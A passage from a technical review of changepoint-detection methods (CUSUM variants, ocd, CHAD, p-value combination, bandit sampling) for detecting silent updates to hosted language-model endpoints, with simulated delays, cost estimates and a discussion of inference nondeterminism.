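3. For each CUSUM, it takes g, the number of rounds since that CUSUM was last zero, and computes U_k(g) for every other probe k.
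4. It adds up U_k(g)² over all the other probes. It also makes a second sum, which includes only the probes where |U_k(g)| is at least √(2 ln p), or 3.03 for 100 probes. The largest value of each sum over the CUSUMs (leaving out those with the smallest assumed shift) gives two off-diagonal statistics, one without a cutoff and one with it.

The monitor raises an alarm when any of the three statistics crosses its own threshold. Because it uses a grid of sizes, it doesn't have to guess a single size b, and the larger sizes in the grid are also the limits that define effective sparsity. One probe with a clear shift is enough to date the change. The monitor can then add the evidence from the other probes from that date on, even if each of them has shifted too little to detect alone.

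When few probes shift, the cutoff removes most of the noise. About 0.24% of U values from unaffected probes exceed the cutoff of 3.03 in either direction, so with 100 probes, an average of about a quarter of a probe passes by chance. If 5 of the 100 probes each shift by 0.45, for a total size of 1, their U values average about 3.1 after 47 rounds, and roughly half of them pass the cutoff.

If all 100 shift by 0.1, the total size is again 1, but the U values average only 0.7 after 47 rounds and few of them pass. The sum without a cutoff then works better, because it benefits from a slight rise in all the squares. Chen and colleagues recorded how long each statistic took on its own when the total size was 1:

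| Probes shifted, of 100 | Diagonal | Off-diagonal with cutoff | Off-diagonal without cutoff | ocd |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 41 | 47 | 74 | 39 |
| 10 | 70 | 52 | 73 | 50 |
| 100 | 170 | 95 | 75 | 73 |

The diagonal statistic usually gave the first alarm when one probe shifted, the sum with the cutoff when 10 shifted, and the sum without the cutoff when all 100 shifted. Running all three together delays detection very little, since ocd, which does this, is as fast as the best single statistic in every row.

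The choice of β did not matter much either. When 10 probes shifted, setting β to four times the true size gave a delay of 47 rounds, and setting it to a quarter gave 55. With one shifted probe, the delays were 28 and 45.

### CHAD: a grid of candidate change times

Moen (2025), in *A grid-based methodology for fast online changepoint detection*, tests a grid of times at which the change might have happened instead of a grid of shifts. For a change g rounds ago, the detector, called CHAD, compares each probe's average before and after:

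C_j(g) = √(g(t − g)/t) × (average of the first t − g rounds − average of the last g rounds)

Statisticians also call this quantity a CUSUM, although it has no reset and is not Page's running sum. Its practical advantage for monitoring a hosted model is that CHAD estimates the mean before the change from all the rounds before the candidate time, whereas most of the earlier detectors assume that this mean is known exactly. Tveten and Glad (2019), in *Online Detection of Sparse Changes in High-Dimensional Data Streams Using Tailored Projections*, warn that ignoring the error in an estimated baseline leads to many false alarms.

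Testing every possible time would mean storing a cumulative total for every round. CHAD keeps the candidates close together in the recent past and spreads them out further back. The grid changes like this:

| Current round | Candidates for the last round before the change |
| --- | --- |
| 17 | 5, 9, 11, 13, 14, 15, 16 |
| 18 | 5, 9, 11, 13, 15, 16, 17 |
| 19 | 5, 9, 13, 15, 16, 17, 18 |
| 20 | 5, 9, 13, 15, 17, 18, 19 |

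Each round adds the newest candidate and, in this stretch, drops an older one. The detector never brings a dropped candidate back, so it can delete that candidate's stored total. After a year of hourly rounds, the grid has 25 candidates instead of 8,759.

Even if the true change time is not on the grid, some candidate will cover at least half of the rounds since the change and none from before it, as long as the change falls in the second half of the record. The remaining new rounds are then included in the "before" average, which shrinks the measured difference by at most a third. In Moen's simulations with a single data stream, the loss compared with testing every possible change time was moderate and greatest for weak changes.

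At each candidate time, CHAD tries different values of s, the number of shifted probes: 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to about √(p ln t), and finally p. For each s, it adds up the squares of the C_j(g) values that pass a cutoff, after subtracting the average expected by chance. The cutoff falls as s grows. After 1,000 rounds with 100 probes and standardised numbers, it is 5.5 for s = 1, 4.4 for s = 4 and 2.8 for s = 16. There is no cutoff for s = p.

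In theory, CHAD also controls false alarms more strictly than ocd. Its thresholds rise slowly with t, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, even if monitoring never ends. The rising thresholds also mean that CHAD takes slightly longer to detect a change later in the record.

Memory is much less of a problem when monitoring a hosted model than when monitoring the fast sensors that motivated this research. A battery of 100 probes run hourly produces 876,000 numbers a year, and an ordinary computer can store them all and test every possible change time between rounds. The fast methods are still useful for setting thresholds by simulation, which repeats a year of monitoring thousands of times. Chen and colleagues provide ocd as an R package. Moen provides CHAD in R and the general grid method in Python.

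### How the delay grows with the number of shifted probes

Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the guaranteed delays of ocd and CHAD follow the same pattern:

- about s log p / ‖θ‖² for a sparse change
- about √p / ‖θ‖² for a dense change

The switch comes near s = √p, or about 45 for a battery of 2,000 probes. For ocd, s is the effective sparsity, and the pattern applies to the average delay. Chen and colleagues' bound on the delay for the worst possible history before the change keeps growing with s even when the change is dense.

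The √p comes from the noise in a sum of squares. Before a change, the sum of U_j(g)² over p probes has a mean of p and a standard deviation of √(2p). After a change, g rounds of new data raise the mean by g‖θ‖², however the shifts are spread. To stand out by c standard deviations, the sum needs

g = c√(2p) / ‖θ‖²

The simulated delays fit this well. With every probe shifted and a total size of 1, ocd took 74 rounds to detect the change with 100 probes (c = 5.3) and 361 rounds with 2,000 (c = 5.7).

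The s log p comes from the number of sets of probes that a sparse change could affect. There are about 270 trillion ways to choose 5 probes out of 2,000, and some of those sets will look unusual by chance. The evidence for the true set has to exceed the evidence for the best of the others, so it must grow with the logarithm of the number of sets, which is 33 here and roughly s log(p/s) in general. The best set of 5 consists of the 5 probes with the largest squares, as Enikeeva and Harchaoui (2013) note in *High-Dimensional Change-Point Detection with Sparse Alternatives*, so the computer does not have to try all the sets.

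No detector can avoid these delays altogether. Enikeeva and Harchaoui studied a fixed record, with no new rounds arriving, and measured the evidence by g‖θ‖² when the baseline is long. They proved that if this is far below √p and also below a constant times s log(p/s), then as p grows, every test's false-alarm rate and miss rate add up to nearly 1, as they would for a coin toss. A test that combines the full sum of squares with the search over sets succeeds once the evidence is well above either limit.

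In monitoring, the detection delay also grows with the required average run length γ. For a fixed battery, any detector's delay is at least about 2 ln γ / ‖θ‖² rounds, apart from a correction that does not grow with γ. Without the correction, this is 17 rounds for γ = 5,000 and a total size ‖θ‖ of 1, close to the 14 rounds for a CUSUM that knows every shift.

Chan derived how this limit changes in large batteries when every affected probe shifts by the same fixed amount. If fewer than about ln γ probes shift, the false-alarm requirement determines the delay. Between that number and about √(p ln γ) shifted probes, the minimum delay grows with log p. With more shifted probes, detection can be immediate. For 100 probes and γ = 5,000, these boundaries are about 9 and 29 probes, although the theory is exact only for very large batteries.

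Moen proved a lower bound on detection delay that also covers shifts of different sizes. CHAD's guaranteed delay is within a factor of about log(2ν) of this bound, where ν is the round in which the change occurs.

### Simulated delays for changes of equal total size

Chen and colleagues compared ocd with the older methods at an average run length of 5,000. In each trial they picked the affected probes at random and gave them unequal shifts, some up and some down, scaled to a fixed total size. They adapted the older rules to detect both directions. These are the mean delays for a total size of 1:

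| Probes | Shifted | ocd | Mei | Xie and Siegmund | Chan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5 | 47 | 126 | 47 | 42 |
| 100 | 10 | 54 | 150 | 53 | 52 |
| 100 | 100 | 74 | 268 | 90 | 102 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 67 | 317 | 80 | 60 |
| 2,000 | 44 | 136 | 596 | 149 | 145 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 361 | 2,127 | 1,020 | 2,075 |

The total size of the change is fixed here, so a change that affects more probes is spread more thinly and takes longer to detect. The earlier table showed the opposite because each extra shifted probe added evidence. With 2,000 probes, the delay more than doubles as the number of shifted probes rises from 44 (about √p) to 2,000, so there is no sudden switch at √p.

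Adding probes that do not shift delays detection only slightly. When 5 probes shift, enlarging the battery from 100 to 2,000 probes adds 20 rounds to ocd's delay. This favours a large and varied battery, provided that the extra probes make it more likely to include one that the update affects.

Chan's rule is the fastest when 5 probes shift, and ocd has its clearest advantage when all 2,000 do. In the second case, the 200-round window holds too little evidence for the mixture rules. Mei's rule is slow throughout, partly because Chen and colleagues had to have it assume the same shift, β/√p, for every probe. That value is far too small when the change is concentrated in 5 of them.

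Moen ran a separate comparison with 100 streams, a change after round 667 of 2,000, and a false-alarm probability of about 5% over the whole record. When 1, 5, 10 or 100 streams shifted, CHAD, ocd, the mixture rules and another method, MdFOCuS, performed very similarly. Mei's rule was clearly slower to detect large changes, and ocd was slightly slower than CHAD when only one stream shifted. CHAD, MdFOCuS and Xie and Siegmund's rule had an advantage when the mean before the change was unknown. For a monitor with a short baseline, this advantage is a better reason to choose CHAD than its theoretical delay.

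### A simpler alternative: combining p-values

A monitor that already computes a p-value for each probe can merge them with the Cauchy combination test, which Miao and colleagues used to audit relays. Writing P_j for the p-value of probe j,

T = (1/p) Σ_j tan(π(1/2 − P_j))

combined p-value = 1/2 − arctan(T)/π

The tangent turns a p-value of 0.5 into 0 and a very small one into a very large number. For example, if five probes have p-values of 0.0005, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the 0.0005 becomes 637 and the others add up to about −1. T is then 127 and the combined p-value is 0.0025, which is still small even though four of the five results are uninformative. The method also tolerates dependence between probes, such as those that share a server, because dependence hardly affects the probability of very large values of T.

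It is much less effective for dense changes. If all five p-values are 0.1, the combined p-value is also 0.1. Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of independent p-values, would give 0.011.

Very high and very low p-values both need care. A probe that gives the same answer every time, before and after, has a p-value of 1. The formula turns that into minus infinity, which would cancel any evidence from the other probes, so the monitor should leave such probes out. Miao and colleagues also raise any p-value below 0.0001 to 0.0001. This is harmless with five probes, but with 100, one shifted probe can never bring the combined p-value much below 0.01. A monitor that tests every hour and allows one false alarm a year would then miss a change in a single probe, however large the change.

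The combined test also doesn't carry evidence over from one round to the next. Suppose one probe in 100 shifts by 1 and the monitor tests each round separately, allowing one false alarm in 5,000 rounds. It would take thousands of rounds to detect the change, compared with 25.5 for the maximum rule. Pooling 24 rounds into each test cuts the delay to about 29 rounds if the change falls at the start of a batch. But as with a fixed window, a batch length that suits one size of change is too short or too long for others.

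### Use on language models so far

No published study appears to have run Mei's rule, the mixture rules, ocd or CHAD on a set of language-model probes. The tests for hosted models mostly compare two samples. Chauvin and colleagues, who suggested a CUSUM as an improvement, track the mean difference over all the tokens in one reply. A mean, like a plain sum, is weak at detecting a change in only one token. Stability Monitor accumulates evidence over time, but it first adds up the distances for all its prompts, which works better for changes that affect many prompts than for changes that affect a few.

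*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes changepoint detection for any series of scores from a language model. Two experiments have tried it on a single series. *Who Drifted* (2026) monitored the scores that a language model gave to other models' answers. A rolling significance test at the 5% level, repeated at every observation, raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged series from one dataset and 67% from another. The Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of the CUSUM, raised false alarms on only 8% and 3%, but it detected a slight increase in the grader's leniency in only 8% and 40% of cases. An e-process, a running measure of evidence that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, detected an artificial shift after 120 observations, compared with 295 for Page–Hinkley.

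*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applied a CUSUM to scores from long dialogues. The researchers developed its settings on GPT-4o-mini and used them unchanged on two other models. Within 33 turns, the CUSUM detected 6 of 18 drifting dialogues on one model and 1 of 18 on the other. A threshold that works for one model may fail on another, so a monitor should use a separate threshold for each endpoint.

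The simulations' average run length of 5,000 may also be too short for this use. Chauvin and colleagues found 36 likely changes in 31 endpoint-years at six of the providers they monitored, or about 1.2 per endpoint per year. With hourly rounds, a detector with that run length would add about 1.8 false alarms per endpoint per year, so most of its alarms would be false.

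## How sparsity changes the delay, and when no alarm comes

In Chan's simulations, each affected probe shifted by a fixed amount, and detectors were faster when a change affected more probes. Chen and colleagues instead fixed the total size of the change in their simulations, and detectors were slower when it was spread over more probes.

If s probes each shift by θ, the total size is θ√s, and the delay is roughly inversely proportional to the square of that size. The table gives ocd's simulated delays for a battery of 100 probes and an average run length of 5,000 rounds. The number in brackets is the typical shift of an affected probe.

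| Total size | 1 probe shifts | 10 shift | All 100 shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 11 (2) | 14 (0.63) | 20 (0.2) |
| 1 | 39 (1) | 50 (0.32) | 73 (0.1) |
| 0.5 | 130 (0.5) | 197 (0.16) | 279 (0.05) |
| 0.25 | 434 (0.25) | 648 (0.08) | 1,065 (0.025) |

Along each row, the total size of the change is constant, and the delay roughly doubles as the change spreads from one probe to 100. When the shift per probe is similar instead, the delay falls as more probes are affected. With hourly rounds, ocd takes 434 hours, or 18 days, to detect a shift of 0.25 in one probe, but 20 hours if all 100 probes shift by about 0.2. Scaling the nearest entries to a shift of exactly 0.25 gives about 80 hours for 10 affected probes and 12 for 100.

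The minimum delay is about 2 ln γ / ‖θ‖², where γ is the average run length. If s probes all shift by the same amount θ, this becomes 2 ln γ / (sθ²), so doubling the number of affected probes halves the minimum delay. Huang (2023) proved in *Optimal Sequential Detection by Sparsity Likelihood* that this limit also holds in large batteries, as long as very few probes shift.

With more than about ln γ affected probes, each further one helps less, and Chan's minimum delay is 2ρ ln p / θ². To find ρ, write ln γ as p^ζ and s as p^(1−β). Then

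- ρ = β − (1−ζ)/2 if β is between (1−ζ)/2 and 3(1−ζ)/4
- ρ = (√(1−ζ) − √(1−ζ−β))² if β is between 3(1−ζ)/4 and 1−ζ

For 10 affected probes out of 100 and γ = 5,000, ζ is 0.47, β is 0.5 and ρ is 0.30, which gives a minimum of 2.7 rounds. The best rules in Chan's and Huang's simulations took 5.6 rounds. The formula is exact only for very large batteries, so it is a rough guide here.

### The cost of the wrong rule

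We can see how much the choice of rule matters by calculating how many rounds, g, each rule needs for an even chance of detection. This simplified calculation assumes that one of 1,000 probes shifts by 0.5 and that the monitor tests once, after g rounds, with a false-alarm probability of 0.00135 (the probability that a normal variable exceeds its mean by more than three standard deviations).

The largest-coordinate test computes each probe's standardised sum U over the g rounds and uses only the most extreme value. With 1,000 probes and two directions, each probe has a false-alarm allowance of 0.00135/2,000 in each direction, which gives a threshold of 4.83. The affected probe's U averages 0.5√g, and this average reaches the threshold after 93 rounds.

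The sum of squares adds up U² over all the probes. Before the change, it has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of √2,000, or 44.7, so an alarm requires the sum to exceed its mean by about 134. The affected probe contributes 0.25g, which reaches 134 after about 540 rounds. A plain average of the 1,000 probes moves by 0.016 of its standard deviation per round and needs about 41,000 rounds, or almost five years.

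The ranking changes if the same total size of 0.5 is spread evenly over all 1,000 probes, so that each shifts by 0.016:

| Rule | One probe shifts by 0.5 | All shift, half up and half down | All shift in the same direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest coordinate | 93 | 10,700 | 10,700 |
| Sum of squares | 540 | 540 | 540 |
| Plain average | 41,000 | Never | 41 |

Detection is almost six times slower with the sum of squares when only one probe changes, and 20 times slower with the largest coordinate when all of them change. Running both tests avoids most of this delay. If each gets half of the false-alarm allowance, the largest coordinate detects a change in one probe after 99 rounds and the sum of squares detects a change spread across all probes after about 570, only 6% or 7% more than with the full allowance.

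An unsuitable rule may not respond to the change at all. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, when all 2,000 probes shifted and the change had a total size of 0.25, ocd took 3,437 rounds to raise an alarm. The two rules with a 200-round window took 5,064 and 5,234 rounds, no sooner than a false alarm would have come without any change.

### What irrelevant probes cost

Probes that an update doesn't touch add noise, and the rules differ greatly in how well they cope with it. These are the rounds needed in the same calculation when one probe shifts by 0.5 and the rest of the battery grows:

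| Rule | 100 probes | 1,000 probes | 10,000 probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest coordinate | 76 | 93 | 111 |
| Sum of squares | 170 | 540 | 1,700 |
| Plain average | 4,100 | 41,000 | 410,000 |

The delay grows roughly as log p when the detector tracks the largest coordinate, as √p when it tracks the sum of squares, and as p when it tracks the average. A benchmark score is a plain average, so adding questions that an update does not affect makes the score much less sensitive to that update.

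Adaptive detectors stay close to the top row when few probes shift. Enlarging the battery from 100 to 2,000 probes increases ocd's delay only modestly, even for weak changes. With 5 probes shifted and a total size of 0.25, the delay rises by 46%.

Moen's guarantee for CHAD also grows slowly. When one probe out of p shifts, the guaranteed delay exceeds that for a single data stream by a factor of at most

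ln(max(2ν, ep)) / ln(2ν)

apart from constants, where ν is the round of the change and e is 2.718. For 1,000 probes, this factor is 1 if the change comes after about round 1,360, or eight weeks of hourly rounds. By then, guarding against false alarms over such a long record already requires a threshold high enough for 1,000 probes.

### Changes that miss the battery

None of these rules can detect a change that affects no probe. If an update affects a fraction q of prompts and the battery is a random sample of p prompts, the chance that the battery includes at least one affected prompt is 1 − (1 − q)^p.

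| Prompts affected | Chance that a battery of 100 includes one | Probes needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 99.997% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | About 30,000 |

If an update affects a fraction q of prompts, the battery needs about 3/q prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected prompt, because e^−3 is roughly 0.05. If the battery misses the change, waiting does not help, because alarms come only at the false-alarm rate. With an average run length of 5,000 hourly rounds, the chance of a false alarm in any given week is about 3%.

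A battery of 3,000 probes is affordable if the endpoint returns log probabilities. At the prices Chauvin and colleagues used, sending 3,000 prompts of 20 tokens every hour, with one token of output each, costs about $1,900 a year. Sending 125 of them each hour, so that every probe runs once a day, costs about $80 a year. The slower schedule has the same coverage, but it takes up to a day to reach an affected probe, and evidence of a weak shift takes 24 times as long to build up.

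Choosing prompts by subject can work better than random sampling when the operator has a particular change in mind, since one suitable probe may be enough to detect it. Random sampling is for changes nobody has thought of. Neither protects against deliberate evasion, because a provider that recognises the probes could defeat the method.

### Rare answers

An update can also affect a probe without changing its common answers. Suppose an answer the model never gave before now has a probability of 1%. The chance that it appears at least once in n replies is 1 − 0.99^n, which reaches 95% at about 300 replies. At one reply an hour from that probe, this takes 12.5 days. If the new answer has a probability of 0.1%, it takes about 3,000 replies, or four months.

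One appearance of a new answer is weak evidence of an update, because the baseline may have been too short to include a rare answer. Suppose an answer is absent from 1,000 baseline replies and appears once in 300 new ones. If the model has not changed, that appearance is equally likely to be in any of the 1,300 replies, so it falls among the new ones 23% of the time. With 10,000 baseline replies, this chance drops to 3%, and the chance that two appearances both fall among the new replies is below 0.1%. A monitor that checks for new answers therefore needs a baseline much longer than the period it is testing.

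Some changes can add the same rare feature, such as an advertisement at the end, to any reply. The monitor can then count that feature across all the probes. With 100 probes and one reply from each per hour, it collects 300 replies in three hours, instead of the 12 and a half days it would need with a single probe.

Log probabilities can make the wait unnecessary. If the answer's first token differs from those of the other answers, and the endpoint lists the 20 most likely tokens, a single reply will often include that token in the list even when its probability is 1%. An endpoint that lists only five is more likely to leave it out.

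### Changes that affect only some requests

A fault may affect requests at random, whatever the prompt. If it affects 16% of them, as in the worst hour of Anthropic's routing error, a detector based on averages takes about 39 times as long to raise an alarm as it would if the fault affected every request.

A detector that examines each reply separately may do better. Suppose a fraction π of replies comes from the faulty server and shifts by μ. For a reply with standardised value x, a mixture CUSUM adds

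ln[1 − π + π exp(μx − μ²/2)]

This has the same form as Xie and Siegmund's statistic, but the mixture is over requests instead of probes. With π = 0.16 and μ = 3, a reply of x = 3 adds 2.7 to the mixture CUSUM but only 1.3 to a standard CUSUM that assumes an average shift of 0.48. An ordinary reply never subtracts more than 0.17 from the mixture CUSUM, so a few replies with large x can soon outweigh many ordinary ones.

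According to a classical formula, restated by Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, the best possible delay is about ln γ / D. Here D is the average evidence per observation after the change, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For one probe and an average run length of 5,000, it gives these approximate delays, in requests:

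| Shift in a faulty reply | All requests affected | 16% affected, ordinary CUSUM | 16% affected, mixture CUSUM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 17 | 670 | 490 |
| 2 | 4 | 170 | 71 |
| 3 | 2 | 74 | 22 |

The mixture CUSUM is only slightly faster when faulty replies look much like normal ones, but more than three times as fast when they stand out. These figures assume that the operator knows π and μ. A real monitor would have to try several values of each, which would make it somewhat slower.

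The mixture gives no advantage when each reply is a single "yes" or "no". Mixing two yes-or-no distributions gives another one, so the share of "yes" answers contains all the evidence. The 39-fold delay is then unavoidable unless the monitor can collect several answers from the same server, perhaps by asking several questions in one request. Storing replies individually also matters, since averaging ten of them first would dilute the one from the faulty server.

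Requests don't always reach a faulty server independently. If the provider assigned whole accounts to servers, and 16% of accounts were on a faulty one, a monitor with one account would have an 84% chance of never reaching the faulty server. It would need 18 accounts for a 95% chance that at least one was affected.

Faults can also recur at certain hours of the day. Suppose a provider switches to a lighter model for three busy hours a day, which shifts a probe by 1. A CUSUM with b = 1 rises by about 1.5 in those hours, falls back within a few hours, and rarely approaches its threshold of 6.7. A separate CUSUM for each hour of the day would detect the switch in about two weeks. A monitor that sent probes only at 4 a.m., outside the busy hours, would never detect it.

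When an operator suspects which other model is answering some of the requests, the share can be estimated directly. Miao and colleagues do this by choosing the π that maximises

Σ_j Σ_z n_j(z) ln[(1 − π) P_old,j(z) + π P_other,j(z)]

where n_j(z) is the number of times probe j gave answer z. For example, if the expected model answers "7" 70% of the time, the other model does so 10% of the time, and the observed share is 60%, the estimate is (0.7 − 0.6)/(0.7 − 0.1), or about 17%.

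They tested the method by resampling stored answers from 240 pairings of models. When half of the requests were diverted, the typical error was 6 percentage points with 50 answers per probe and 3 points with 200. The estimate assumes that requests are diverted at the same rate for every probe, and it requires a baseline for the other model.

### Gradual rollouts and temporary changes

Providers often release a new version to a growing share of users. Liang and colleagues extended the delay formula to changes like this, whose strength varies with time. Their growth function G(n) is the total expected evidence in the first n rounds after the change, and detection takes about as long as G(n) takes to reach ln γ. For a constant shift of total size ‖θ‖, G(n) is n‖θ‖²/2.

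If the shift grows in a straight line to its full size over R rounds, the evidence grows with the cube of time:

G(n) = n³‖θ‖² / (6R²), for n up to R

The table applies this to a change with a final total size of 1 and an average run length of 5,000 hourly rounds:

| Length of rollout | Best delay, in hours | Share of rollout complete at detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate | 17 | 100% |
| 1 day | 33 | 100% |
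| 1 week | 113 | 67% |
| 30 days | 298 | 41% |

A longer rollout delays detection, but the monitor can still detect the update while many users have the old version. An ordinary CUSUM does almost as well if the whole change is in one probe. With b = 1, the CUSUM starts to climb when the shift passes 0.5, halfway through the one-week rollout, and crosses the threshold after about 130 hours.

The choice of baseline matters more. If a monitor compares each day with the day before, a 30-day rollout changes the daily average by only about a ninth of a standard deviation each time, so the monitor will probably never raise an alarm. The baseline should therefore stay fixed until there is an alarm, as it does in Stability Monitor.

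Mei's sum is no longer at a disadvantage when the shifts are small and some probes shift before others. In Chan's simulations of these staggered changes, Mei's sum and Chan's rule both had a delay of 20.7 rounds for shifts of 0.5.

A change that fades may go undetected. Liang and colleagues showed that their detection guarantee holds if the evidence per round shrinks like 1/n^a with a below 1, but fails if it shrinks like 1/n. In that case, G(n) grows only like c ln n for some constant c, so it takes about γ^(1/c) rounds to reach ln γ. If c = 1, the delay is about as long as the average run length, so a false alarm is likely to come before the change is detected.

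A similar limit applies to temporary changes. If a change lasts 16 hours, as the July 2025 Grok incident did, and the monitor sends one round an hour, the total size must be at least √(2 ln γ / 16) for the evidence to reach ln γ before the change ends. For γ = 5,000, a detector that knows every shift in advance needs a total size of just over 1. In the simulations above, ocd needed a total size of about 2 to detect a change within about 16 rounds, and at that size it still took 20 rounds when all 100 probes shifted. Sending four rounds an hour would halve the required size if the noise in successive rounds is independent.

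### Many probes or many replies per probe

When the number of replies per hour is fixed, using more probes means collecting fewer replies from each. Averaging m independent replies multiplies a probe's shift by √m, so four replies double it. Suppose a monitor can collect 1,000 replies an hour, an update affects 1% of prompts, and one reply from an affected prompt shifts by 0.1. The table gives the number of rounds the largest-coordinate test needs for a 50% chance of detection, assuming that the battery includes the expected number of affected probes, or one if that number is below one.

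| Probes | Replies per probe | Chance of including an affected probe | Rounds needed if it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 | 10% | 15 |
| 100 | 10 | 63% | 190 |
| 300 | About 3 | 95% | 430 |
| 1,000 | 1 | Over 99.99% | 1,100 |

From 100 probes upwards, the expected total size is the same in every row. Ten times as many probes include ten times as many affected ones, but each gets a tenth as many replies. The extra probes improve coverage but leave less evidence per probe. A sensible approach is to decide the rarest change worth detecting, include about 3/q probes for it, and use the rest of the budget for repeated replies.

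A few different probes are worthwhile even for a change that affects nearly every prompt, although this calculation seems to favour repetition in that case. An update affects some prompts more than others, and a single prompt may happen to be insensitive to it. With border inputs, using several prompts worked better than repeating one. Repetition also has diminishing returns when replies in the same round share some of their noise. If a quarter of the variance of one reply is common to the whole round, repetition can at most double the shift.

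The timing of the replies also affects the delay. Leshin and colleagues normally collect their 800-request fingerprints every few hours. Sending 800 requests every eight hours costs the same as sending 100 every hour. After a large change, the next round would come four hours later on average under the eight-hour schedule, but only half an hour later under the hourly one. A small change that needs 14,400 requests, like their temperature change, would take six days to detect under either schedule if the detector combined the evidence without loss. Frequent small rounds are therefore usually preferable, as long as each contains enough replies for the test to work.

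A monitor can divide its request budget unequally among the probes. Suppose it has 1,000 probes and 100 requests an hour, and one probe shifts by 0.5. If the probes take turns, each gets one reply every ten hours, and the 93 replies needed in the earlier calculation take 930 hours. The monitor could instead use 80 requests an hour for the rotation and keep 20 for any probe whose U passes 3. The affected probe would typically reach that level after 36 replies, or 450 hours. About three unaffected probes would also be above it by chance at any time, but even if they shared the 20 extra requests an hour, the affected probe would collect its other 57 replies in about half a day. This roughly halves the delay without using more requests.

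Statisticians study this idea as bandit changepoint detection, named after the problem of choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. *Bandit Change-Point Detection for Real-Time Monitoring High-Dimensional Data Under Sampling Control* (2020) considers the case where a change affects few data streams and the monitor can sample only some of them each round. *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection* (2021) proves a lower limit on the delay and gives a method that matches it when false alarms are rare. The method regularly samples other options so that it can't settle permanently on an uninformative one.

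*Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes a monitor that samples one stream at a time to detect a change of unknown size in one of them. The monitor usually samples the stream that looks most likely to have changed and sometimes explores others, but less often over time. Its delay is close to the best possible by a standard approximate measure. For a hosted model, however, the monitor should never stop exploring, because the next update may affect different probes.

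## Setting the alarm threshold under real serving noise

The simulated delays for ocd, CHAD and the older rules are mostly based on a known baseline and independent, normally distributed values. None of these conditions holds on real endpoints, so a threshold that gives 5,000 rounds between false alarms in a simulation may give only a few hundred on a live endpoint.

### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

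Computers round the numbers they store, so the order of additions can change the result. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes to 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes varying answers mainly to changes in batch size, the number of requests the server processes together. This differs from the common explanation that chips run many additions at once and finish them in an unpredictable order. The operations that produce a reply normally give identical results for an identical batch, but batch size affects how the chip splits each sum among its cores, and so the order of the additions. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which a user can neither see nor control.

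The lab sent a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, the best version of that software took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26, so providers have a reason not to use it.

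In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the noise in token probabilities. They repeated exam questions 50 times on four models and four kinds of chip, in batches of 2 to 16 requests. The noise grew with batch size and was about the same on every chip. It was substantial for tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 and 1, although the scores used to compute the probabilities were equally noisy across the whole range.

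Noise affects a token's probability and its log probability differently. If two tokens hold nearly all the probability and noise changes the gap between their scores by e, a token with probability q changes by about q(1 − q)e, and its log probability by about (1 − q)e. The log probability of a 99% token therefore changes by only about 0.01e, while that of a 1% token changes by about 0.99e. A monitor has to estimate the noise separately for each number it records.

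Hardware adds to the variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the chips can change replies significantly, especially in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) also attributes variation to software libraries that do not fix the order of their additions, and to gradual changes in hardware and software. Two kinds of chip can produce log probabilities with the same spread but different averages, so an endpoint that uses both may return two clusters.

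### How the textbook assumptions fail

A monitor must estimate each probe's mean from a limited baseline. With m independent rounds, the estimate has a standard error of 1/√m, in units of the probe's standard deviation. The error in the estimate stays the same in every later round, so it affects a CUSUM like a small permanent shift. The table shows the effect of a baseline mean that is wrong by one standard error in the direction that causes more false alarms. It uses the one-probe CUSUM with an assumed shift of 1 and a threshold meant to give an average run length of 5,000 rounds.

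| Rounds in the baseline | Error in the mean | Actual average run length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.2 | 580 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1,600 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 2,800 |
| 2,500 | 0.02 | 4,000 |

Detectors for smaller shifts are affected more. With an assumed shift of 0.4 and a baseline of 100 rounds, the same bad luck cuts the average run length from 5,000 to about 800. When this happens, the CUSUM keeps climbing on the same probe, in the same direction, from the moment the baseline ends.

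A longer baseline is the main remedy, but the monitor can also correct for a short one. With a baseline of m rounds, each probe's standardised sum U over the last g rounds has a variance of 1 + g/m instead of 1. For 2,000 probes, m = 1,000 and g = 100, the sum of U² across the probes averages 2,200 instead of 2,000, which is 3.2 standard deviations too high even when nothing has changed. Dividing each U by √(1 + g/m) removes the excess. CHAD's comparison of the rounds before and after a candidate time already includes this correction.

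Probes in the same round often reach the server under the same load, so their noise can rise and fall together. This shows up as correlation between the probes' baseline values. If an alarm rule averages 100 probes and every pair has a correlation of only 0.1, the average has 3.3 times the standard deviation it would have if the probes were independent. A limit set at three standard deviations on the assumption of independence then gives a false alarm in 18% of rounds instead of the intended 0.13%.

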